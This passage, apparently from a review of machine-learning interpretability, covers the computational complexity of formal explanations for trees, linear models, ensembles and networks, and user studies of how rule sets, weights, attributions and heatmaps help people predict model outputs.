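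Counting rules still has some value under this definition. Ordyniak and colleagues show that the problems they study are manageable when there are few rules, because computing time may grow explosively with the number of rules but only polynomially with the rest of the model's size. Limiting only the length of the rules does not guarantee this.

### One input or all inputs

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) extend the approach to whole models in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*. They define a global sufficient reason as a set of features that is a sufficient reason for every input. The set is fixed, but the values of its features change with the input. For Model 1, the set contains fever, age and oxygen, because each affects the output for at least one kind of patient.

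| Smallest sufficient reason | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| For one input | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| For all inputs | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

It may seem odd that the whole-model question is easier for trees and networks. The explanation is that one input can have a huge number of minimal sufficient reasons, meaning reasons from which no feature can be removed. Suppose a hospital admits anyone with at least 10 of 20 findings. For a patient with all 20, any ten findings form a minimal sufficient reason, which gives 184,756 of them. By contrast, Bassan and colleagues prove that a model has only one minimal global reason. A program can find it by going through the features in any order and discarding each one that the model doesn't need. (This result concerns computing time, so it does not conflict with the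 finding that per-instance explanations are at least as accurate as whole-model explanations of the same length.)

The opposite is true of linear models, because a small weight may matter only in rare combinations. Suppose the unit for Model 1 had a fourth feature with a weight of 0.1. It would change the output only if some of the other weights added up to at least 1.4 but less than 1.5. No selection from weights of 1, 1 and 2 does, so the feature is redundant. With hundreds of different weights, it is known to be hard to find out whether any selection has a sum in such a narrow range.

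A global sufficient reason is a set of features, so it doesn't describe how a model's output depends on them. The set "fever, age and oxygen" is also a global sufficient reason for Model 3, which sends home everyone with low oxygen, and for every other model whose output depends on all three features. The size of the set is a stricter version of the "features used" count for rule sets, because it excludes features that appear in the rules but never affect an output.

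In *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025) study a whole-model explanation that does contain values, namely conditions that every input with a given output must satisfy. In Model 1, every discharged patient has normal oxygen, so an auditor knows that the model never discharges a patient with low oxygen. Checking such a condition is easy for decision diagrams and linear models, and coNP-complete for neural networks.

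The method's conditions can contain "and" but not a general "or", because a full description with "or" can be exponentially long. The method therefore finds no informative condition for admission in Model 1, where patients can qualify in two ways and the two groups have no single finding in common.

### What makes ensembles hard

An ensemble combines the votes of several models. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) analysed ensembles of decision trees and of linear models in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*. For both, checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete and finding the smallest one is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as they are for neural networks. Exact Shapley values for the ensemble's final class are also hard to compute. TreeSHAP avoids this problem by explaining the trees' combined score instead of their vote.

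The problems remain hard even when every model in the ensemble has a fixed, small size. Small trees can represent the individual rules of a rule set, and *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* shows that a program can quickly turn any rule set into an equivalent random forest.

Reducing the number of models helps when the models are trees. Two trees with 100 paths each give at most 10,000 pairs of paths to check, but ten such trees give up to 10²⁰ combinations. Two linear models are already enough to make the problems hard. One model can vote "yes" when a weighted sum is at least some number, and the other when the same sum is at most that number. Both can vote "yes" only if some selection of weights adds up to exactly that number, and deciding whether one exists is again the hard problem about sums of weights.

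### Reasons that hold for most inputs

A global sufficient reason often contains nearly every feature, because a feature has to be included if it matters for even one input. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) relaxes this requirement by measuring the relevance of a set of features. Relevance is the probability that the model gives the same output for a randomly chosen patient and a second patient who matches the first on those features. The table shows the relevance of some sets in Model 1, assuming all eight kinds of patient are equally common.

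| Features that match | Relevance |
|---|---|
| None | 53.1% |
| Fever | 56.3% |
| Fever and age | 62.5% |
| Oxygen | 81.3% |
| Oxygen and fever | 87.5% |
| All three | 100% |

Two patients with low oxygen always get the same output. Among patients with normal oxygen, a quarter get a bed, so two of them get the same output with probability 1/16 + 9/16 = 5/8. The average for oxygen is therefore (1 + 5/8)/2 = 13/16, or 81.3%.

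Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that a simple algorithm finds a minimal set of features with relevance above any chosen threshold. It starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the one whose removal lowers relevance least. With a threshold of 80%, it removes fever and age from Model 1 and keeps oxygen. The method works because removing a feature can never raise relevance when relevance is averaged over all patients.

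For a single patient, removing a feature from the set of known features can raise the probability of getting the same output. For example, a 70-year-old with a fever and normal oxygen gets a bed. Among all patients, 62.5% get a bed, but only 25% of those with normal oxygen do, so removing oxygen from the set raises the probability. Such increases make it NP-hard to find a minimal set for one input, even in a decision tree with independent features.

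The polynomial-time result for whole models applies to decision trees whose features are statistically independent. It also applies to any model that produces outputs in polynomial time, including neural networks and tree ensembles, if relevance is computed only over a fixed set of recorded cases. The algorithm guarantees that no feature can be removed from the set it finds, but a different set may be smaller. For networks and tree ensembles on recorded cases, Bassan and colleagues also prove limits on how much larger a similar algorithm's set can be than the smallest one, if the features are independent. No such limit is possible for explanations of one input unless P equals NP.

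The result for recorded cases has two limitations. With 1,000 recorded patients, the algorithm needs only the network's 1,000 outputs, so it can't distinguish two networks that differ only on other patients. It can also return a useless answer. If the hospital recorded weight to the gram and no two patients weighed the same, each patient would match only themselves, so weight alone would have a relevance of 100% for every possible model.

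Koriche and Bounia similarly object that recorded cases cover a negligible part of the input space when there are many features. They instead assume that features are independent and that every combination of values can occur. Their algorithm submits inputs to a black-box model and looks for the most relevant set of at most k features. It breaks the output into a sum of patterns, each of which involves particular features, and estimates the largest ones. If the outputs are +1 and −1, then

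relevance of K = ½ × (1 + Σ c²)

where the sum runs over the patterns that involve only features in K, and c is the size of each pattern. In Model 1, the constant pattern has size 1/4 and the oxygen pattern has size 3/4. The relevance of oxygen is therefore ½ × (1 + 1/16 + 9/16), which is again 13/16.

With high probability, the algorithm finds a set whose relevance is within a chosen margin ε of the best possible. Its running time is polynomial in the number of features and in (ck/ε)^k, where c is now the largest number of values a feature can take. For yes/no features and a margin of 0.1, this term is 1,600 for a set of two features and 10 billion for a set of five, so the guarantee is practical only for short explanations. In experiments on neural networks, the algorithm found the best set more often than a method that adds one feature at a time, especially for larger sets. Because the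 algorithm assumes that features are independent, it again has the problem of counting inputs that could not occur.

Like average absolute attributions, relevance stays the same if every output of Model 1 is reversed. A nurse who knows only that oxygen has a relevance of 81.3% can't tell whether low oxygen leads to a bed or a discharge. Koriche and Bounia distinguish their explanation, which identifies the features that largely determine the outputs, from a surrogate model.

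### Hard in theory, easy in practice, and the reverse

Hardness results describe how computing time grows in the worst case, and many real models are far from the worst case. Thirty yes/no features give about a billion combinations, and a computer can check a short rule set on all of them within minutes. Calautti and colleagues point out that SAT solvers, programs that search for values that make a logical formula true, have computed explanations very efficiently even for problems that are hard in theory. Audemard and colleagues say that experiments are needed to show how hard their nine tasks are in practice, and Ordyniak and colleagues warn against drawing immediate practical conclusions from their theorems.

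The definition also can't be used to judge whether one particular model is interpretable, because computational complexity describes how work grows across a whole class of models. Model 1 can be written as a rule set, a decision tree or a linear unit. These three classes have different complexity results, but all three versions of Model 1 give the same eight outputs, and a computer can answer any of the questions about them almost instantly.

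Fast computation doesn't imply human understanding either. A table that lists the output for every combination of thirty yes/no features has about a billion rows, too many for anyone to read. Yet such tables are highly interpretable by this definition, because all the questions in this section take polynomial time relative to the size of the table.

An answer that can be computed quickly may still be too long for a person to use. Suppose a linear model has 1,000 yes/no features with equal weights and gives a positive output when at least 500 of them are "yes". For an input where all 1,000 are "yes", a program can find a smallest sufficient reason immediately, but that reason contains 500 features. Koriche and Bounia cite psychological research in which people could typically handle only four or five interacting variables.

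Barceló and colleagues accept much of this, acknowledging that their results depend on the worst case and on which questions they chose. They do not claim that theirs is the right definition of interpretability. They present their work as a test of whether common beliefs about interpretable models match a formal measure. The beliefs match the measure well when trees and linear models are compared with neural networks, but later work showed that they do not match it for rule sets, which many people consider the easiest models to read.

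## Which explanations help people predict what a model will do?

Complexity theory measures how much computation it takes to answer a question about a model. Researchers can also ask people such questions, and Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two ways to do this. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they predict how a given change to the input would change the output. For Model 1, the triage rules, "Does a 70-year-old with a fever and normal oxygen get a bed?" is a forward question, and "Would this patient go home if the fever passed?" is a counterfactual one.

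A score on either test means little unless we know whether the person could still see the explanation. A nurse who answers correctly with Model 1's rules in view can follow the rules, while one who answers correctly from memory has learned the model. Attributions need more care because they can reveal the answer. This 70-year-old's Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so anyone can add them up to get 1, which means "admit", without knowing anything about how the model treats other patients.

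### Longer rule sets take more time

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured how the size and wording of a rule set affect the people who use it. The researchers recruited 900 online workers, 150 for each of six experiments. They wrote the rules by hand to resemble learned ones. The rules described which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants kept the rules in view while they answered forward questions, counterfactual questions, and verification questions about whether a given output fitted the rules.

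The design was the same for food and for medicines. One experiment varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each line's output (2 or 5). Another varied the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5), which are combinations of conditions that recur in the rules. Each was either named and defined separately or written out in full wherever it occurred. The third experiment varied how often the rules repeated the same condition (2 to 5 times). The table gives the estimated effect of each change on the time people took to reach a correct answer.

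| Change to the rule set | Extra seconds, food | Extra seconds, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each output | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Concepts and naming them each had a statistically significant effect for both food and medicines, while repetition had no significant effect for either. According to the text, extra lines had a significant effect only for food, but the reported p-values suggest that the effect was significant only for medicines.

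Naming a compound condition shortens a model, but in these experiments names slowed people down. Lage and colleagues suggest that people may have had to read both the definition and the rule that used it, instead of a single line. The concepts were also unfamiliar, and every question required all of them, so the result isn't evidence against established names such as body mass index. Lage and colleagues cite an earlier study in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made simulation faster.

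None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think complexity affected response time instead because they had told participants to put accuracy before speed. Accuracy did depend on the type of question. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer to a counterfactual question were about a quarter of the odds for a forward question when the topic was medicines, and less than a fifth when it was food. Participants could get half of the counterfactual questions right by guessing, so the gap in understanding may be larger.

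The number of rules is a fair measure of reading time, at least between two and ten lines, but it did not predict whether careful readers would reach the right answer. Counting conditions makes a model look less interpretable when it repeats conditions, which slowed readers little or not at all, and more interpretable when it introduces new concepts, which slowed them the most. Lage and colleagues suggest that designers of learning algorithms should worry less about repetition and more about length and new concepts. It is unclear whether each line would still add about one second if there were hundreds of rules. If it did, a single question about the 12,802 rules that Lal and Mithal extracted from their income network would take more than three hours.

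A rule set's layout can matter as much as its length. In *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) gave 338 people 18 rules that used eight features. When participants had to find the most common prediction among the rules that matched a described person, giving each feature its own column cut about 19 seconds from the roughly 40 they needed. At one second per line, the rate from the other study, deleting all 18 rules would save about as much time, but the studies used different tasks, so this comparison is rough.

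### People do not always prefer shorter rules

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) separates two properties that researchers often group as interpretability. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, a test that is essentially forward simulation. It is more plausible if people are more likely to accept it as an explanation.

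The evidence on whether people find smaller models easier to understand is mixed. Fürnkranz and colleagues quote Pazzani, who wrote in 2000 that no study had shown that they do. In later experiments, according to Lage and colleagues, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people simulated a house-price model less accurately when its explanation was longer, while Allahyari and Lavesson found that larger models can sometimes be more interpretable.

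The case for short rules is weaker still for plausibility. Gamberger and Lavrač supplemented medical rules with "supporting factors", features that a rule does not use but that differ markedly between the classes. Medical experts found the rules more plausible with these additions, in line with earlier results by Kononenko. Supporting factors help a doctor judge whether a rule fits what is known about the disease, though they do not help the doctor apply the rule.

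Fürnkranz and colleagues compare two rules learned from the same data on mushrooms. One rule classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it has a foul odour. The other does so if it has a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring. The first rule covers 2,160 mushrooms and the second covers 2,192, all of them poisonous. The odour rule is much quicker to apply, but Fürnkranz and colleagues think the longer rule looks more convincing because it doesn't rely on a single criterion.

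In a series of online experiments, 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgments about which of two rules was more plausible. Each pair typically consisted of a short rule and a long one that covered a similar number of cases. The rules concerned traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, films and mushrooms. Participants showed no general preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four subjects they had a weak preference for longer ones.

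A rule's content also affects these judgments. In an earlier study of rules about cities, people gave high ratings to the rule that a city has a high quality of life if many events take place there. They gave low ratings to a rule that required at least one music recording and at least 22 companies or organisations. The preferred rule was shorter, but it also named a more obvious reason for liking a city.

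Finding a rule plausible doesn't show that a person can use it to predict what a model will do. Participants in the online experiments never had to apply the rules, and Fürnkranz and colleagues deliberately chose topics on which most people could not judge whether a rule was true. People might therefore prefer the longer of two rules but make more mistakes when they apply it.

### Fuzzy systems

Researchers working on fuzzy systems were slow to involve the people who read them. Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues noted in *Interpretability and complexity of design in the creation of fuzzy logic systems* (2018) that many studies had claimed to improve interpretability by reducing the number of rules, but none had considered interpretability and complexity from a human perspective. Their user study examined how people perceive both when creating a fuzzy system. Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues later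 studied hierarchies of small fuzzy systems in *Toward a Framework for Capturing Interpretability of Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems* (2021), using participatory design, which involves future users in the design process.

Perceived interpretability has the same weakness as plausibility. Forward simulation would be a much harder test for fuzzy rules, because the rules alone don't determine the output. A fair test would have to show participants the membership functions too, or ask only for a rough answer such as "high" or "low". Showing the membership functions would test whether people can do the calculation, while asking for a rough answer would test whether the words in the rules lead them to the right expectations, as the semantic constraints on fuzzy sets are meant to ensure.

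### Decision trees against weights

*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared two ways of explaining small neural networks. One network rated wines as low or high quality, and the other classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Each used six features. The researchers replaced the class names with "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants could not rely on associations with the names.

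Some participants received a decision tree, others received a linear formula, and a third group saw one or the other at random. The formula chooses a class by whether the weighted sum of the features is positive or negative. Trees had a depth of 2 or 3, and formulas had three or six weights. Both explanations were surrogates for the whole model, so the same tree or the same weights applied to every wine, whereas the attributions that LIME or SHAP produces change from one case to the next. The experiment therefore compares two formats for a whole-model explanation, and better predictions with weights would not be evidence that per-instance explanations work better.

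Each of the study's 340 participants made 40 forward predictions, some with the explanation in view and some without, and learned the network's actual output after each one. They then completed 40 counterfactual tasks, in which they had to change one feature to switch the network's output. Half the cases belonged to each class, so guessing would be right 50% of the time on the forward predictions.

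| Forward predictions | Tree in view | Tree from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Wine | 74.8% | 63.9% |

Participants made a fair number of mistakes even though they could see the tree and it required at most three tests per case. The researchers chose cases so that each surrogate matched its network 90% of the time, so a person who followed the tree perfectly would score 90%. A score of 78.7% implies that participants departed from the mushroom tree in about one case in seven, assuming they did so equally often when the tree was right and when it was wrong.

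Participants given weights did about equally well whether they could see the weights or had to remember them. From memory, they scored 72.3% on the wine data, significantly more than the 63.9% scored by participants given trees. With the explanation in view, they scored 65.6% on the mushroom data, well below the 78.7% for trees. Rawshan and colleagues offer two reasons for this reversal: the mushroom features combine in less linear ways, which suits a tree, and the mushroom tree was slightly smaller than the wine tree.

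Earlier interviews with 24 students help explain why trees were harder to remember. To use a tree from memory, a person has to recall the right feature and the right threshold at every step. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72. With weights, a person can use a rougher method, remembering only that alcohol counts towards one class and vinegar taint towards the other, and checking which values are high. When the researchers simulated participants' reasoning on a computer, this rough method was right for 73.3% of wines, while attempts at mental arithmetic were right for only 48.1%. For mushrooms, the arithmetic did better, at 62.7% against 52.8%.

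It isn't clear how much of the 63.9% from memory came from the trees. Participants saw the network's output after every prediction, so they could have learned some patterns from the examples alone. The study had no group that received only this feedback.

Counterfactual tasks were harder. For wine, participants shown weights succeeded in 43.6% of attempts and those shown trees in 26.8%. For mushrooms, the study found no significant difference between formats. These scores partly reflect the quality of the surrogates. An attempt succeeded only if the network itself gave a different output, but participants saw only the surrogate and were told to change the feature as little as possible. Suppose the tree splits wines at 11% alcohol, but the network's output for one wine switches at 11.5%. Someone who raises the alcohol from 10% to 11.1% has read the tree correctly and still fails. In the computer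 simulations, larger steps past the threshold succeeded more often, which fits this explanation. A surrogate with 90% fidelity on typical cases can therefore still mislead people about how to change the network's output.

Neither the depth of the tree nor the number of weights had a significant effect. This agrees with the finding by Lage and colleagues that extra length doesn't reduce accuracy, but the range was narrow. A tree of depth 2 contains at most three tests and a tree of depth 3 at most seven, so the result can't show whether a tree with a hundred tests would reduce accuracy.

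### Attributions in and out of view

*CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested explanations of individual model outputs. Participants predicted the outputs of models that used five features to classify wines, types of forest or people's incomes. One group saw LIME or SHAP attributions as coloured bars pointing towards one class or the other. Another saw "importance" scores, which showed how strongly features supported the output without naming the class. A control group saw no explanation.

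The study had 335 participants, who each completed two sessions. Each session began with ten training cases, in which people predicted the output, saw the explanation if their group had one, predicted again and then learned the answer. They then predicted the output for 18 new cases with the explanation and 18 without it, and received no feedback. This design directly measures whether people can predict unseen cases on their own.

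| Correct predictions | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions in view | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Importance scores in view | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Attributions out of view | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Importance scores out of view | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| Never saw an explanation | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

The difference is clearest in the forest results, where people predicted 94.7% of the outputs correctly with attributions in view. Without them, the same people scored 56.6%, slightly less than those who had never seen an explanation. In preliminary interviews, everyone who saw attributions ended up comparing the total length of the bars on each side. They had learned to read the chart without learning how elevation or distance to water affected the classification.

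The results with importance scores support this reading. These scores come from the same attributions but omit the direction, so people can't find the answer by adding up the bars. For forest types, accuracy was only 61.7% when people were shown importance scores.

On the other data sets, people may have learned something that lasted. Those who had trained with attributions scored 11 percentage points higher than the control group on income and five points higher on wine, even when they could no longer see the attributions. The main text describes this as sustained learning, but in the detailed statistical tests, only one of the six comparisons between a trained group without its explanation and the control group is significant, the one for importance scores on wine. The study could easily have missed a real benefit, because only about one participant in seven was in the control group, or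 roughly 16 for each data set. Twenty training cases are also few for learning a model.

Even an explanation that is faithful to the model can't help people once they stop using it. Rawshan and colleagues also fitted several models of human reasoning to each participant's answers to infer how people had reached them. When participants saw importance scores, between 22% and 35% of sessions best matched a strategy of ignoring the explanation and relying on a few features the person had come to regard as relevant. One interviewee gave up on importance scores because predictions based on them were "sometimes wrong anyway".

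### Explanations that are partly wrong

Researchers usually score attribution methods by how faithfully they reflect the model, on the assumption that more faithful explanations help people more. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by making explanations wrong by a known amount. Nobody knows the correct explanation for a real network, so they simulated both the data and the classifier.

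Each case was a jagged curve of 200 points, to which the researchers had added a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B, spanning 30 points. The rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could rarely spot the relevant one without help. A heatmap marked a region of the curve as important. For some participants this region matched the added peak or valley completely, and for others it was shifted so that the overlap was 85%, 70% or 55%. The heatmap didn't show which class to choose, so participants couldn't read the answer from it as they could from the coloured bars.

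After 20 training cases with feedback, the 200 participants predicted the classifier's output for 20 new cases without feedback. They then described the pattern they thought the classifier used.

| Overlap | Participants | Correct predictions | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the explanations with 70% and 55% overlap were almost useless. The difference between those two levels was negligible, and the difference between 85% and 100% was too uncertain to interpret. An attribution method that starts from a low enough correctness score could therefore gain 15 points without helping anyone. But overlap with a known region is only one measure of correctness, and common fidelity scores for LIME or SHAP might relate to understanding differently.

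Participants shown fully correct heatmaps averaged 69.0%, but their scores varied widely. Of the 51 participants, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 cases correctly, while many of the others did little better than chance. Some people seem to have had trouble with the format itself. Across all four groups, 23 participants described only the coloured areas and did not mention the curve underneath.

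Participants who predicted accurately did not always describe the pattern accurately. Only 12 of the 23 successful participants identified it as peaks and valleys. Nine described something else, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without forming a correct idea of the classifier, or they may have struggled to put an abstract shape into words.

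People judged their own understanding poorly. In the groups with 70% and 55% overlap, 40% and 37% of participants said they understood how the AI worked, although both groups performed barely better than chance. Self-ratings were related to performance only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and even then only loosely.

The test cases were new, but every group saw a heatmap for each one, so the experiment can't show whether people could predict the classifier's outputs unaided. They probably could not, even if they knew the rule, because they would still have to find the right peak among the random ones. In this task, a heatmap mainly shows people where to look in each new case, rather than teaching them something they can later use without one.

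### Participants and models

Most of these experiments excluded many people before analysing the results. Lage and colleagues kept 367 of their 900 recruits, mainly excluding those who made mistakes in both sets of practice questions. *Rules or Weights?* excluded 300 people through a comprehension check and kept 340, and *CoAX* excluded 165 and kept 335. The checks removed workers who were rushing to get paid, but they probably also removed people who found the explanations confusing. A hospital that introduces a new model can't exclude the nurses who fail the practice questions, so the accuracies above may be too high for ordinary users.

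The participants were mostly online workers with no expertise in the subject, and the researchers often chose unfamiliar subjects or disguised familiar ones. Yuan and colleagues renamed the features in their rules after minerals because, in a pilot with rules about diabetes, people answered from intuition and paid little attention to the rules. Doctors' greater knowledge could help them remember a rule that makes medical sense, but it could also lead them to predict what the model ought to do instead of what it does.

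The models in these experiments were either small or made up. The real models in the 2026 experiments used five or six features, while the activity data EVOTER was tested on had 561. With that many features, no one could compare all the bars of an attribution chart at a glance, and showing only the largest few would mean the bars no longer added up to the output. Participants also had little time to learn. Sessions averaged 35 minutes in *CoAX* and 51 in *Rules or Weights?*, whereas a nurse might work with the same triage model for years.
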